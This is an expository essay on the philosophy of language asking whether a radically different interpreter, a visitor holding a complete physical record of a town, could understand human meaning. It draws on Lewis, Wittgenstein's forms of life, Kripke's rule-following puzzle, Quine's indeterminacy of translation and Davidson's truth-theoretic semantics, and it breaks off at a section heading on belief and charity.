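# Can a radically different interpreter understand human meaning?

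## The question and the terms it uses

People rely on a mostly shared background to understand one another's words. They have similar bodies and senses, need the same things to stay alive, and grow up among customs their neighbours know. Philosophers of language and mind ask whether a mind without this background could understand what people mean. An interpreter is anyone, human or not, who tries to work out what a speaker means, believes and wants.

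### A visitor with a complete record

Suppose a visitor has a complete physical record of a small human town. It covers every inhabitant's movements, every sound wave that leaves a mouth, the light that reaches each eye and the state of each brain cell. It also includes the history of all this and the laws that connect it. The visitor cannot see or hear as humans do. She does not eat, age or feel cold, and she comes from no society with families, shops or funerals. She reasons well and has as much time as she likes. One morning a woman in the doorway of the bakery says "It's raining", and the man behind her opens his umbrella. What could the visitor learn from her record of this event about what the woman meant?

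The philosopher David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined a record of this kind for a single man, Karl. It contains the masses and charges of the particles that compose him, the forces he exerts on his surroundings, his physical history, and the causal and counterfactual dependences among these facts. The interpreter must use this record to work out Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences. He knows nothing else about Karl, but he has what Lewis calls our general theory of persons, a mass of common-sense platitudes about how belief, desire, speech and behaviour are normally related. The visitor has the same kind of data but may lack the platitudes, which would make her task harder.

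### Basic terms

Intentional content is what a thought or sentence is about and what it says. The woman's sentence and the man's belief both have the content that it is raining. "Intentional" is a technical term here and has no special link with intending to do something. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives "aboutness" as its closest synonym. Content is an odd thing to look for in a physical record, because a thought can be about something far away, long gone or unreal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* illustrates this by noting that Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if both exist, but a person can admire Sherlock Holmes even though he doesn't exist.

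Non-intentional terms, such as those of physics or bodily movement, describe things without using the concepts of meaning, belief, desire or reference. In Lewis's example, "Karl's fingers move along certain paths and exert certain forces" is in non-intentional terms, whereas "Karl signs a cheque" is not. The visitor's record contains only statements of the first kind.

A reduction states, in non-intentional terms, what it is for something to have a given content. One much-discussed proposal is that a speaker means addition by "plus" if she is disposed to answer questions of the form "x plus y" with the sum.

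Content supervenes on physical facts if no two cases can differ in content without differing in some physical fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates supervenience with a forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule. Her copy must have the same arrangement of colours as the original, so that arrangement supervenes on the painting's microphysical properties. Who painted it and its price at auction can still differ, because they depend on facts outside the canvas. The content of a sentence may likewise depend on facts outside the speaker's brain, which is a reason for the visitor's record to cover the whole town and its past as well.

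Reduction requires supervenience, but whether supervenience is enough for reduction is disputed and depends on how strictly one defines reduction. Lewis presupposed that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believed or meant. He added that this does not imply that the facts about belief and meaning can be stated in the language of physics, although he thought they could.

Ludwig Wittgenstein used the phrase "form of life" for the activities, reactions and needs within which people use a language. The townspeople's talk of rain, for example, belongs with getting wet, minding it, carrying umbrellas and bringing in the washing. He used the phrase rarely. Boncompagni (2015), in *Elucidating Forms of Life*, counts five occurrences in the *Philosophical Investigations*, and commentators still disagree on whether he meant one form of life or many. If there are many, human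 travellers already face a mild version of the visitor's problem whenever they arrive among strangers.

### Finding out what someone means, and what makes it so

Two questions are easily confused here. The first, whether the visitor could find out that the woman meant that it was raining, is about what an interpreter can do. The second, what makes it the case that she meant this and not something else, is about meaning itself. It belongs to metasemantics, the study of what makes words and thoughts have the contents they have.

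Much of the classic literature addresses the metasemantic question, even where it seems to be about how an interpreter finds out what someone means. Lewis asks "how do the facts determine these facts?" and uses the all-knowing interpreter to dramatise that question. He says explicitly that he is not describing a real-life task of getting to know Karl. W. V. O. Quine's doubts about translation also concern the metasemantic question. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes them as "not epistemological but constitutive". Quine claimed that there is no determinate meaning to discover, rather than that meanings are hard to discover.

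Whether the physical facts determine what the woman meant constrains, but does not settle, whether the visitor could know it. If nothing determined which of two things the woman meant, the visitor could not be faulted for failing to decide between them, and the woman's own sister could do no better. If the physical facts do determine it, the record contains enough to fix the meaning, but the visitor might still have no way to work out the meaning from it. One set of facts can determine another by logical necessity even though nobody could know this by reasoning alone. The visitor would need principles that connect movements with meanings, and Lewis takes his from human common sense, which the visitor may lack.

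### How an interpreter can differ

"Radically different" covers at least three things, and they need not go together.

An interpreter may differ from humans in senses and body. Thomas Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, imagines a Martian scientist with no understanding of visual perception. Nagel holds that the Martian could understand lightning, clouds and the rainbow as physical phenomena as well as any human physicist, but could never understand the human concepts of them or their place in human experience. He thinks that the more another creature differs from oneself, the less success one can expect in taking up its point of view. The difficulty also arises within our own species, between a person deaf and blind from birth and everyone else. Nagel's main argument is about experience, however, and his remark about concepts is an aside. A critic could accept everything he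 says about the experience of seeing lightning and still hold that a sightless Martian might master the word "lightning".

An interpreter may also differ in interests and values. Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, points out that people do not believe everything their senses make available to them. He does not normally know the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers in a room, for example, although he could easily count. His rule for working out someone's beliefs is to attribute the truths that the person's experience has made available and that are relevant to the person's interests. An interpreter with no idea of what matters to people would apply this rule badly and credit them with the wrong beliefs. Lewis relies on shared values even more openly. His version of the principle of charity, which requires an interpreter to take a speaker to be mostly right and mostly consistent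 by the interpreter's own standards, assumes that the two share a system of basic values beneath their different desires. He allows for some variation through training, such as a liking for raw eel. The visitor needs nothing that the townspeople need, so she differs from them far more than this, and she might see no reason why anyone would open an umbrella.

The remaining difference is in concepts and reasoning. Nagel suggests that there may be facts humans could never represent, however long the species lasted, because our structure does not permit the necessary concepts. The visitor might likewise be unable to represent some facts about us. BonJour rightly separates this worry about missing concepts from Nagel's worry about points of view, since a creature might have human eyes and still lack a concept that humans use every day. Reasoning matters because an interpreter has to extrapolate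 from a limited number of cases. Philosophers use the invented word "grue" for things that are green before some specified time and blue after it. A visitor who naturally sorted things into grue and not grue would draw different conclusions from the same cases than we would.

Dennett argues that this difference can only go so far, because an intelligent being that observes, theorises and communicates must already regard itself as having beliefs and desires. On his view, the visitor therefore has some grasp of these concepts from her own case, even if she fails to apply them to us.

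A person blind from birth lacks one of her sighted neighbours' senses but shares their needs, customs and ways of reasoning. A being with perfect human vision might be indifferent to pain. Evidence about one case is therefore weak evidence about the other.

### What counts as understanding

The answer also depends on how much we expect of the interpreter. Prediction means foreseeing what speakers will do, translation means matching their sentences with one's own, and participation means using their words correctly in new cases, as one of the speakers.

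Dennett developed a thought experiment of Robert Nozick's about prediction without the rest. Martians of vastly superior intelligence predict everything that humans do from physics alone. A human overhears Mrs. Gardner on the telephone, agreeing that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss and asking him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. A Martian makes the same prediction, but he has to calculate the path of every vehicle on the way, so the human's success looks like magic to him. Dennett concludes that the Martians miss something perfectly objective. People can order 500 shares of General Motors by indefinitely many different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, and a physical description of any one of these does not show what they all have in common.

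Translation would give the visitor some of what the Martians lack. She might pair "It's raining" with a sentence of her own about water drops falling from clouds. To participate, she would also have to use the sentence correctly in new situations, knowing that a garden sprinkler does not count, that people may argue about drizzle, and that a remark about rain can be a way of declining a walk. These abilities do not form a simple scale on which each includes the one before it. The townspeople participate without effort but cannot predict the vibrations of anyone's vocal cords, which the visitor could do from the first day.

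The philosophy of law has a close parallel. Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, sets out the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinctions between ways of regarding a rule, such as the rule that men bare their heads in church. One observer can record how often men take off their hats and what happens when someone doesn't. Another can report that the church's members accept the rule, without accepting it himself. A member who does accept it says "You ought to take off your hat" and criticises those who do not. He need not think the rule morally right, and may accept it out of self-interest or just to do as others do. If using words is like this, the visitor might participate without sharing the townspeople's reasons. But a rule about hats specifies which movement complies with it, and many words have no such specification for the next case.

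### Four test words

The difficulties are not the same for every word, and four words bring out the main ones.

The word "rabbit" raises the question of what a word refers to. Quine imagined a translator who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, and the speaker would say yes and no in the same situations on either reading. The visitor has the same problem with the English word. The choice of reading doesn't affect her predictions, since the townspeople will make the same sounds whichever is right, but it matters when she tries to translate.

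The word "plus" raises the question of how a rule applies to new cases. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a puzzle that Saul Kripke published in 1982. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57, and now answers "125" to "68 + 57". A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she used to mean "quus", a function that gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. By her old usage, the right answer would then be 5. All her past answers fit both functions. The visitor can predict that the baker will say "125", or that late in the evening he will say "115" by mistake, but she also needs to know what makes the first answer correct and the second a mistake.

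"Cruel" is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling a man cruel describes his behavior and condemns him for it. The visitor can use the record to list the acts the townspeople have called cruel. It is less clear whether she could extend the list to a practical joke, a strict teacher or a cat with a mouse without caring about suffering, or at least understanding why the townspeople care about it.

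The word "red" involves sensation. The visitor can measure the light a ripe tomato reflects, and could sort tomatoes with an instrument as reliably as a greengrocer sorts them by eye. If Nagel is right about the rainbow, the visitor would still lack the human concept of red.

A visitor who can predict every use of "red" may still be unable to translate "rabbit" with confidence, and a visitor who can do both may still not understand "cruel".

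### Four positions

Philosophers who follow Wittgenstein hold that understanding a speaker requires a shared form of life. Donald Davidson, in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), held that evidence available to someone who does not understand a language can verify a theory of what all its sentences mean. On the position that grew out of such work, an interpreter could in principle understand any speaker. On a third view, the physical facts fix what people mean, so a sufficiently powerful reasoner who had all of those facts could work it out. Others hold that nobody can explain meaning in non-intentional terms, even with a complete physical record.

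## Wittgenstein's case that understanding needs a shared form of life

Wittgenstein's readers have assembled the argument that an outsider could not understand a speaker from his short numbered remarks, most of them in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), published two years after his death. He never made the argument explicitly himself. Some of the remarks support it, while others suggest that an outsider could understand a speaker rather well.

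### Language as part of an activity

Early in the book Wittgenstein invents a language of four words: "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". A builder calls out a word, and his assistant brings the stone he has learnt to bring. Someone could connect the word "slab" with the right shape of stone and still not know that he was meant to fetch one. Wittgenstein compares the word to a brake-lever, which is a brake-lever only together with the rest of the mechanism. He calls the words, together with the actions that belong to them, a "language-game".

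In §19, Wittgenstein says that we can easily imagine a language consisting only of orders and reports in battle, and that "to imagine a language means to imagine a form of life". In §23 he says that speaking a language is part of an activity, or of a form of life. There are countless ways of using sentences, and new ones arise while people forget others. In *Forms of Life*, Hacker (2015) doubts that the battle language is so easy to imagine. He asks why speakers who can shout "Look out!" in battle wouldn't also do so when hunting, and how they would teach the words to their children. Hacker considers this a harmless weakness in the example. It may even help Wittgenstein's point, because a word that has a use in one activity soon acquires uses in others, and an interpreter has to know about those too.

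The visitor's record of the bakery includes the umbrella as well as the sentence, so it contains the surroundings that Wittgenstein thinks a word needs to have meaning. But §§19 and 23 don't settle whether an interpreter must live as the speakers do or only know how they live.

### The explorer in an unknown country

In §206 Wittgenstein imagines an explorer in a country whose language is quite strange to him, and asks in what circumstances the explorer would say that the people there gave orders, understood them, obeyed them or rebelled against them. Wittgenstein answers that we interpret an unknown language by reference to "the common behaviour of mankind". For example, an explorer who hears a shout and then sees a man closing a gate can guess that the shout was an order to close it.

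In §207 the people of this country carry on the usual human activities and seem to talk as they do so. The explorer finds what they do intelligible, but he cannot learn their language, because there is no regular connection between the sounds they make and their actions. The sounds still matter to what they do, since a gagged person falls into confusion, as one of us would. Wittgenstein concludes that "there is not enough regularity for us to call it 'language'."

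These people live just as the explorer does, but he cannot understand them because there is nothing to understand. A shared way of life is therefore not enough for interpretation, but it is harder to say whether it is necessary. In §243 Wittgenstein imagines people who speak only to themselves as they go about their activities. He says that an explorer who watched and listened might succeed in translating their language into ours, and could then predict their actions because he would overhear their resolutions and decisions. The explorer would do this without anyone talking to him or teaching him. Like him, the visitor can only watch and listen, but she is not human.

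### Agreement in judgements

In §241 an imaginary opponent asks whether human agreement then decides what is true and what is false. Wittgenstein replies that what people say is true or false, and that they agree in the language they use. This is "not agreement in opinions but in form of life". He adds in §242 that people who want to communicate must agree in judgements as well as in definitions. For example, what we call "measuring" depends partly on our getting fairly constant results.

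Hacker explains that even if people all accept that a certain ruler is one metre long, this amounts to nothing unless they also agree on how to lay it against things and read it. If they agreed on all this but never got the same result, the practice of measuring would cease to exist. A majority cannot make a short table long by voting, but without a great deal of agreement people could not measure at all, correctly or incorrectly.

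An outsider might fail to agree in this way. In §185 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (revised edition, 2009), a teacher trains a pupil to continue number series and checks his understanding up to 1000. The teacher then asks him to carry on adding two, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil says that he did go on in the same way. Wittgenstein compares him to someone who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist. Going over the old examples doesn't help, because the pupil understands them in his own way too. The visitor might likewise agree with the townspeople on every use of "rain" so far and disagree on the next.

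### What the explorer has to share

Donald Davidson also approached meaning through an interpreter among strangers, and Hopkins, in *Wittgenstein, Davidson, and Radical Interpretation*, finds a good deal of common ground between him and Wittgenstein. On Hopkins's reading of §§206 and 207, the explorer interprets speech by matching it with action. The explorer supposes that an utterance expresses a certain intention, then checks whether the speaker's other behaviour makes sense as coming from the same intention. Hopkins asks us to imagine trying to learn a foreign language from the radio alone, without knowing what the broadcasts are about. We would fail, however clear the sounds were. We can make some sense of actions without speech, but we often can't tell exactly what a silent person thinks.

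Hopkins also argues that the explorer cannot first collect the regularities and then interpret them, because seeing an arm movement as closing a gate is already interpreting it. This is a difficulty for the visitor, since people can close a gate by many different movements, just as they can order shares in many ways in Dennett's example. She will find a regular connection between sounds and actions only when she sorts the movements by what people are trying to do. But nothing in Hopkins's account requires her to want the same things herself. He takes the monologue people of §243 to show that, although communication needs agreement, an interpreter can interpret people without communicating with them.

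Glock (2014), in *Reasons for Action*, sees similarities between Davidson and Wittgenstein but stresses the differences. Davidson's interpreter relies on the principle of charity, taking the speakers' beliefs to be mostly true. Glock objects that we must generally understand what people say before we can judge whether it is true. He thinks the interpreter and the speakers need to share patterns of behaviour rather than beliefs, and that this presupposes common perceptual capacities, needs and emotions. Davidson also regards a language as a sum of individual ways of speaking, whereas Wittgenstein regards it as a practice with shared rules, which an individual speaker can break.

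In *On Safari with Wittgenstein, Quine and Davidson* (2024), Glock adds that interpreting from scratch is a special case. He thinks Quine, and for a long time Davidson, were wrong to hold that all understanding of language rests on it, even between neighbours. On his view, the man in the bakery hears that it is raining and opens his umbrella, without working out a theory of what the woman's sentence means. The visitor has to interpret because she has no other way to understand what is said.

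If Glock is right about needs and emotions, the visitor lacks something that every human explorer has. But Wittgenstein does not mention needs or emotions in §206. Glock infers them, and the inference is stronger for sharing a need than for recognising one. A man who has never smoked can see why a colleague keeps going out into the rain to smoke, though he has had other cravings and the visitor may never have had any.

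### The strange country and the lion

The best-known remark on this subject comes from what older editions call Part II of the book. The 2009 edition prints this part as a separate fragment, with a warning that it was work in progress. There Wittgenstein attacks the idea that other people's thoughts are hidden inside them. If he sees someone writhing in pain with an evident cause, he doesn't think that the person's feelings are hidden from him. But he grants in §325 that people can baffle one another completely. A traveller in a country whose traditions are all foreign to him does not understand the people, even if he speaks their language perfectly. This is not because he can't tell what they are saying to themselves. The older translation reads, "We cannot find our feet with them."

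Two remarks later, in §327, he writes, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." He gives no argument for this. On one reading, we could not translate the lion's words, because a lion does not share the human behaviour by which we interpret a language. On another, we might translate its sentences and still not understand the lion, just as the traveller in the strange country does not understand the people there.

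The comparison with the traveller fits the context better, since the traveller already speaks the language. It also fits §207, where Wittgenstein refuses to call something a language because it lacks a regular connection between sounds and actions. If the lion can talk, there is presumably some such connection, which an explorer could use to start interpreting it. Lions hunt, sleep and guard their cubs, and we understand these activities well enough. Someone who thinks the lion would be untranslatable could reply that we might learn its words for "gazelle" and "now" from the hunt, but not the meaning of what it said at other times.

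Wittgenstein's remark is about humans trying to understand a lion, while the visitor is trying to understand humans. If the difficulty comes from a lack of common behaviour, it should arise in both directions. But no human has ever had a complete physical record of a lion's life, and Wittgenstein did not consider what such a record would add.

### The wood-sellers

Wittgenstein's *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, first published in 1956, describes an imaginary people whose language looks easier to understand than a lion's. They pile up wood to various heights and sell it at a price proportional to the area of ground the pile covers. Their reason is that anyone who buys more wood must pay more. Wittgenstein asks how he could show them that a pile covering more ground need not contain more wood. He could take a pile they considered small and spread out the logs until it was big by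 their standards. This might convince them, but they might instead say that it was now a lot of wood and cost more, and that would be the end of the matter. In that case, he thinks, we would presumably say that they do not mean what we mean by "a lot of wood" and that they have a quite different system of payment.

We can translate much of this language. We can pick out the words for wood, coins and numbers, and if we translate "a lot of wood" as "wood that covers a lot of ground", we will predict every price correctly. We could even trade with these people at a profit by buying a tall stack, spreading out the logs and reselling them. The wood-sellers would have no grounds for complaint under their own rules.

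But we don't know why anyone would pay for wood in this way. We don't know whether people who burn it expect the spread-out pile to keep them warm for longer, or why every seller doesn't spread out his logs before the market opens. Our translation also fails in new cases. If a pile has a gap in the middle, we don't know whether the gap counts towards the area, because we don't know why the area matters. We can predict and partly translate, but we could not yet use their words as they do.

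According to Hacker, some commentators held that Wittgenstein's descriptions of the wood-sellers, and of people who measure with elastic rulers, stop making sense when we try to think them through. Hacker disagrees. He says that elastic rulers make sense in a suitable setting, and that we use something like them whenever we convert money at fluctuating exchange rates. The wood-sellers' practice can also make sense in a suitable setting. Suppose that their ground is always deep in mud and that they use wood only to walk on. A buyer then wants to cover as much ground as possible, so pricing wood by the area it covers is sensible. Wittgenstein himself recommends this kind of exercise to anyone who believes that our concepts are absolutely the correct ones. He says that if they imagine certain very general facts of nature to be different, other concepts will become intelligible to them.

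In this case, we come to understand the wood-sellers by finding a purpose in what they do, and we can recognise it without living in a swamp ourselves. Until we find one, we are like the traveller who knows the language of the strange country but cannot understand its people.

In *The Availability of Wittgenstein's Later Philosophy* (1962), Stanley Cavell observes that we learn words in certain contexts and are then expected to project them into further ones. Nothing guarantees that we will all make the same projections, not even a grasp of universals or a book of rules. We mostly do because we share routes of interest and feeling, a sense of humour, and a sense of what is outrageous, what is similar to what, and when a remark is a rebuke. Cavell takes Wittgenstein's "forms of life" to mean these shared responses, which speakers usually have and the traveller lacks.

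The word "warm" illustrates Wittgenstein's point. A child who has learnt to call soup warm soon applies the word to a coat, even though an unworn coat is no warmer than the air around it, and later to a welcome. People who feel the cold see the connection without anyone explaining it, but the visitor doesn't feel the cold, and in her record the soup and the coat have very little in common.

### The argument in steps

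The materials above support an argument of this form:

1. Use fixes the meaning of a word.
2. Use extends to new cases, and no definition or list of past cases settles by itself what the correct use in a new case is.
3. Speakers nevertheless mostly go on in the same way, because they share a form of life.
4. To understand a word is to be able to go on with it as its speakers do.
5. Nobody can go on as the speakers do without sharing their form of life.
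6. So an outsider cannot understand what the speakers mean.

Wittgenstein and Davidson both accept premise 1, about use, and Glock quotes Davidson as saying that use creates meaning. A record of movements is not yet a description of use, even though people use words in public, which seems to favour the visitor. In §200 Wittgenstein imagines a game of chess translated, by certain rules, into a series of yells and stamps. He asks what right we would have to say that two people yelling and stamping in this way were still playing a game. The visitor has a record of all the movements but still has to find out which of them belong to a game, an order or a complaint.

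Premise 2, about new cases, relies on Wittgenstein's argument in §§198–201 that an interpretation cannot determine meaning by itself, because it would itself need interpreting. The pupil who writes 1004 illustrates the premise, which we can grant for now.

Premise 3 combines a fact, that speakers mostly agree in how they apply rules, with an explanation of that fact. Wittgenstein is more guarded about the explanation. He writes that he has not said why mathematicians do not quarrel over calculations, only that they do not. But Hacker quotes a manuscript in which Wittgenstein does explain the agreement, attributing it to training, drill and the forms of our lives.

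The training that Wittgenstein describes in §208 already relies on human reactions, so it might not help an outsider. The teacher shows the pupil what to do, the pupil copies him, and the teacher guides him by expressions of agreement, rejection, expectation and encouragement. An outsider who could not tell a frown from a smile, or had no interest in approval, would learn little from this teacher.

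Premise 4 identifies understanding with being able to go on. Wittgenstein says that "to understand a language means to be master of a technique". But he also allows that an explorer who only observes the monologue people might translate their language, and that a traveller might master a language without understanding the people who speak it. He evidently uses "understanding" in more than one sense. If we reserve the word for participation, premise 4 is true by definition, but then the conclusion doesn't rule out the visitor predicting what the townspeople do and perhaps translating what they say.

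Premise 5 is the weakest step. Wittgenstein easily explains that the pupil hears the order to add two as we would hear an order to go up in twos as far as 1000, then in fours as far as 2000, with the step growing by two after every further thousand. We do not share the pupil's reaction, since we would write 1002 after 1000, but we can continue his series and say that he will write 2006 after 2000. So one can go on as someone else does without sharing what makes it natural to him.

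A defender of the premise can answer that our language can describe the pupil's way of going on briefly, but the visitor's language may have no short description of how we use "warm" or "cruel". Wittgenstein makes a similar point about judging whether an expression of feeling is genuine. Some people judge this better than others, and people can learn to do it through experience and the occasional tip, but not by taking a course. There are rules, but they don't form a system, and only experienced people can apply them correctly. The evidence includes subtleties of glance, gesture and tone. Wittgenstein says he may recognise a genuine loving look yet be quite unable to describe how it differs from a pretended one.

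This suggests that much of what the visitor needs can't be given to her as a formula. She might still learn it from experience, since Wittgenstein does not say that experience is useless to someone whose reactions differ. Cavell's account has the same gap when we use it to defend premise 5. He explains how people project their words alike, but other creatures might do so in some other way.

### What a form of life is

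Who counts as an outsider depends on what a form of life is, and Wittgenstein's readers disagree widely about that. Moyal-Sharrock (2016) reviews the main interpretations in *Wittgenstein on Forms of Life, Patterns of Life and Ways of Living*. Newton Garver's is biological. He holds that there is one human form of life, as there is one canine and one bovine form, and that the capacity for language distinguishes ours. He thinks we can equate the human form of life with "the common behavior of mankind", which is nearly the phrase in the 1953 translation of §206. The 2009 edition has "shared human behaviour", and the German could mean behaviour shared by all human beings or only by the explorer and the people he has met.

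Gordon Baker and Hacker hold that forms of life are primarily cultural, so there are many human ones. Hacker points out that Wittgenstein elsewhere equates imagining a language with imagining a culture. Even counting varies between cultures, since some societies were satisfied with "1, 2, 3, 4, 5, many".

Wittgenstein also uses "form of life" much more broadly. At the start of the second part, he asks whether only those who can talk can hope, and says that the manifestations of hope are modifications of "this complicated form of life". Hacker takes him to mean how language-using creatures in general live. Hacker argues that nobody can hope for what she knows to be impossible or inevitable, so a creature that hopes must grasp these limits, which he thinks requires language.

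If forms of life are biological, premise 5 includes every human being and permanently excludes the visitor. If they are cultural, she is an outsider, but so is anyone who has just arrived from abroad, and such people often settle and learn, though she may have much more to learn than they do. If all language users share a form of life, a visitor with a language of her own is not an outsider, and the argument does not apply to her.

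Moyal-Sharrock thinks that the biological and cultural readings each leave something out. She follows Cavell, who distinguishes a vertical sense, which separates human beings from other forms of life, from a horizontal sense, which separates human cultures from one another. She also follows Gertrude Conway, who speaks of one human form of life and many forms of human life. This distinction helps explain Wittgenstein's example of the strange country, where a traveller can learn the language because he shares the human form of life but still fails to understand the people because he lacks the local one.

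The visitor lacks the local form of life and much, but not all, of the human one. Moyal-Sharrock argues, against Garver, that the human form of life includes the natural conditions in which people live as well as their behaviour. For example, mountains do not spring up in half an hour, and cats do not grow on trees. These conditions hold for the visitor as well as for the baker.

### Too weak or too strong

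The main objection to the argument is that no sense of "shared" supports premise 5. Hacker asks whether the Elizabethans shared our form of life and answers "Surely not", although they spoke the same language. If understanding required a form of life this specific, we could not understand Shakespeare, and nobody could translate a Japanese novel. So the defender has to require less, perhaps only that speakers and interpreter eat, seek shelter, avoid injury and bring up children. The Elizabethans meet this requirement, but so would aliens who ate, built houses and raised their young. If the requirement is only to have purposes and regular ways of acting, the visitor herself may meet it. The defender could insist on membership of our species, but this by itself doesn't explain how anyone understands anything.

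Hacker says there is no context-free answer to what counts as the same form of life, and that Wittgenstein did not need one. This is fair to Wittgenstein, who wanted to remind philosophers that language is part of a way of living. But it does not help anyone who wants to use the notion to exclude the visitor.

The best reply is to give up the idea of a single test. Wittgenstein imagines people who did not generally agree in their judgements of colour, one calling a flower red and another calling it blue, and asks whether we would have any right to call their words colour-words. He answers that "there are evidently differences of degree here". Similarly, he says that another people's mathematical technique might differ from ours more or less, up to the point where we no longer recognised it. What an interpreter must share may likewise vary from word to word. To follow the builder's "Slab!",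 she needs little more than to notice that he wants stones. To call a coat warm, she needs some grasp of what the cold does to people, and to recognise a rebuke, she needs to know a good deal about how they regard one another. An Elizabethan would easily understand the bakery customer's remark about the rain but would have some trouble with what we call a rude question.

The reply keeps the link between understanding and a shared life but gives up the general conclusion in step 6, so the visitor is no longer shut out of human language as a whole. She should do best with words whose use depends on things she can sort for herself, and worst where speakers extend a word because of a feeling she does not have. Wittgenstein's remarks do not settle whether she must have the feeling or need only know when the townspeople have it and what it leads them to do.

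## Quine and Davidson on interpreting a speaker from scratch

Wittgenstein describes an explorer among strangers whose language he doesn't know, but doesn't say how the explorer should work out what their words mean. Quine and Davidson each described in detail how this could be done. Their interpreter starts with no knowledge of the speaker's language and has to rely on the speaker's words, behavior and surroundings. Quine concluded that there is less to find out about meaning than people suppose. Davidson adapted Quine's procedure and argued that we cannot make sense of a language that is wholly untranslatable into our own.

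### Quine's translator

Quine called the task radical translation. A translator who hears "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past starts by writing down "Lo, a rabbit", because she would say that herself. To test this guess, she needs to recognise the speaker's words for yes and no. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, these are "Evet" and "York". She points to a rabbit of a different colour, asks "Gavagai?" and hears "Evet". When she points to an owl and asks again, she hears "York".

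After enough of these tests she knows what Quine called the sentence's stimulus meaning, the set of stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it or dissent from it. Quine defined it in terms of stimulations, such as patterns of light on the eye, rather than rabbits, because he held that all our information about the world comes from impacts on our senses. "Gavagai" and "Lo, a rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning if the same stimulations prompt the speaker and the translator to say yes and no. The method works best with observation sentences such as "It's raining", to which nearly all speakers respond alike on a given occasion, and less well with sentences such as "Rabbits are animals", to which people assent whatever is in front of them.

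The visitor has a record of every pattern of light that reaches the townspeople's eyes, so she could list the stimulus meanings of their sentences more accurately than any human translator. But she has no eyes, so none of her sentences can have the same stimulus meaning as one of theirs. She would have to match sentences by the objects that prompt them, such as rabbits, instead of by patterns of light.

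These tests cannot rule out a second translator's "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". They also cannot rule out a third's "Lo, a rabbit-stage", meaning a brief slice of a rabbit's life, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to its present stage.

The translators might try to settle the matter by pointing first to the rabbit's ear and then to its tail, and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the speaker says yes, he seems to be talking about the whole rabbit. But to ask the question in his language, they must already have translated his expression for "the same as". The second translator can take this expression to mean "part of the same rabbit as", and then he also expects a yes. He can adjust his translations of the speaker's words for "one", "two" and "another" in similar ways. Quine concluded that nothing in what speakers do settles what their terms refer to, a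 thesis he called the inscrutability of reference.

Quine argued separately that the translation of whole sentences is indeterminate. He thought that two incompatible theories of nature could agree with every possible observation. An interpreter who has correctly matched all of a foreign physicist's observation sentences must still decide which theory to attribute to him, and more than one choice will fit everything he is disposed to say. This is the indeterminacy of translation proper, and it would remain even if we could settle what "gavagai" refers to.

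### Less to understand

Quine denied that there is a single correct translation to discover because he was a physicalist. He held that either the physical facts settle a matter or there is no fact about it. For example, the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas settles its temperature. For meaning, he took the relevant physical facts to be people's dispositions to observable behaviour. These fit several translations, so he held that no fact makes any one of them the correct one. If he is right, a visitor who used the rabbit-part dictionary would not have missed any fact about what the speakers meant.

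Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, points out that Quine's argument would be the same if the translator were God. The argument's conclusion depends on the claim that only behavioural dispositions could determine meaning. Byrne attributes this claim to Quine's verificationism, roughly the view that a statement's meaning is nothing more than the observations that would count for or against it. The visitor's record also covers brain states and causal history. If the human visual system follows whole moving bodies rather than their parts or stages, for example, this might be a reason to prefer "rabbit". Someone who thinks such facts help to fix meaning can accept Quine's account of assent and dissent and still deny that reference is inscrutable.

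### What Davidson's interpreter has to produce

Davidson, who was Quine's student, wanted the interpreter to produce more than a dictionary. A person can learn from a dictionary that a certain Finnish sentence translates a certain Hungarian one without understanding either. According to Ludwig's *Davidson and Wittgenstein*, Davidson asked for a theory that would interpret everything the speaker says or could say, and that someone could verify without already knowing the speaker's beliefs, desires and intentions in detail.

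A speaker has finitely many words but can form any number of sentences from them. Williams, in *Davidson on reference*, starts from "Asa runs". A speaker can negate this sentence, join the result to the original with "and", negate the whole, and so on without end. Nobody could learn these sentences one at a time. The theory therefore has to cover each word and include rules for working out when a sentence is true from its words and how they are combined.

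Davidson took the form of such a theory from the logician Alfred Tarski. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* illustrates it with German. One axiom pairs "Schnee" with snow. Another says that "ist weiss" applies to an object if and only if the object is white. Together with a rule for combining the two expressions, they imply:

"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

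Davidson needed a theory that implied a T-sentence for each sentence the speaker could utter. A T-sentence has the form "*s* is true if and only if *p*", where *s* names a sentence of the speaker's language and *p* is a sentence of the interpreter's. Tarski had required *p* to translate *s*. Davidson could not require this without assuming what he wanted to explain, so he asked only that the T-sentences be true.

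Requiring only that T-sentences be true seems too weak. Snow is white and grass is green, so it is also true that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. Davidson replied that the theory's axioms must give correct results throughout the language. A theory that pairs "Schnee" with grass will give the wrong result when Germans point to snow and say "Das ist Schnee". He also regarded T-sentences as empirical laws, which must hold even in circumstances that never arise. The T-sentence about grass fails this test, because if snow were not white, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false even if grass were still green.

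These replies exclude the theory about grass, but not one on which "ist weiss" applies to an object if and only if the object is white and 2 + 2 = 4, since the added clause is true in all circumstances. A human interpreter would discard the clause because it complicates the theory without changing what the predicate applies to, and Davidson allowed simplicity to count. The visitor can do the same, but her choice will then depend on what she finds simple.

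### Belief, meaning and charity

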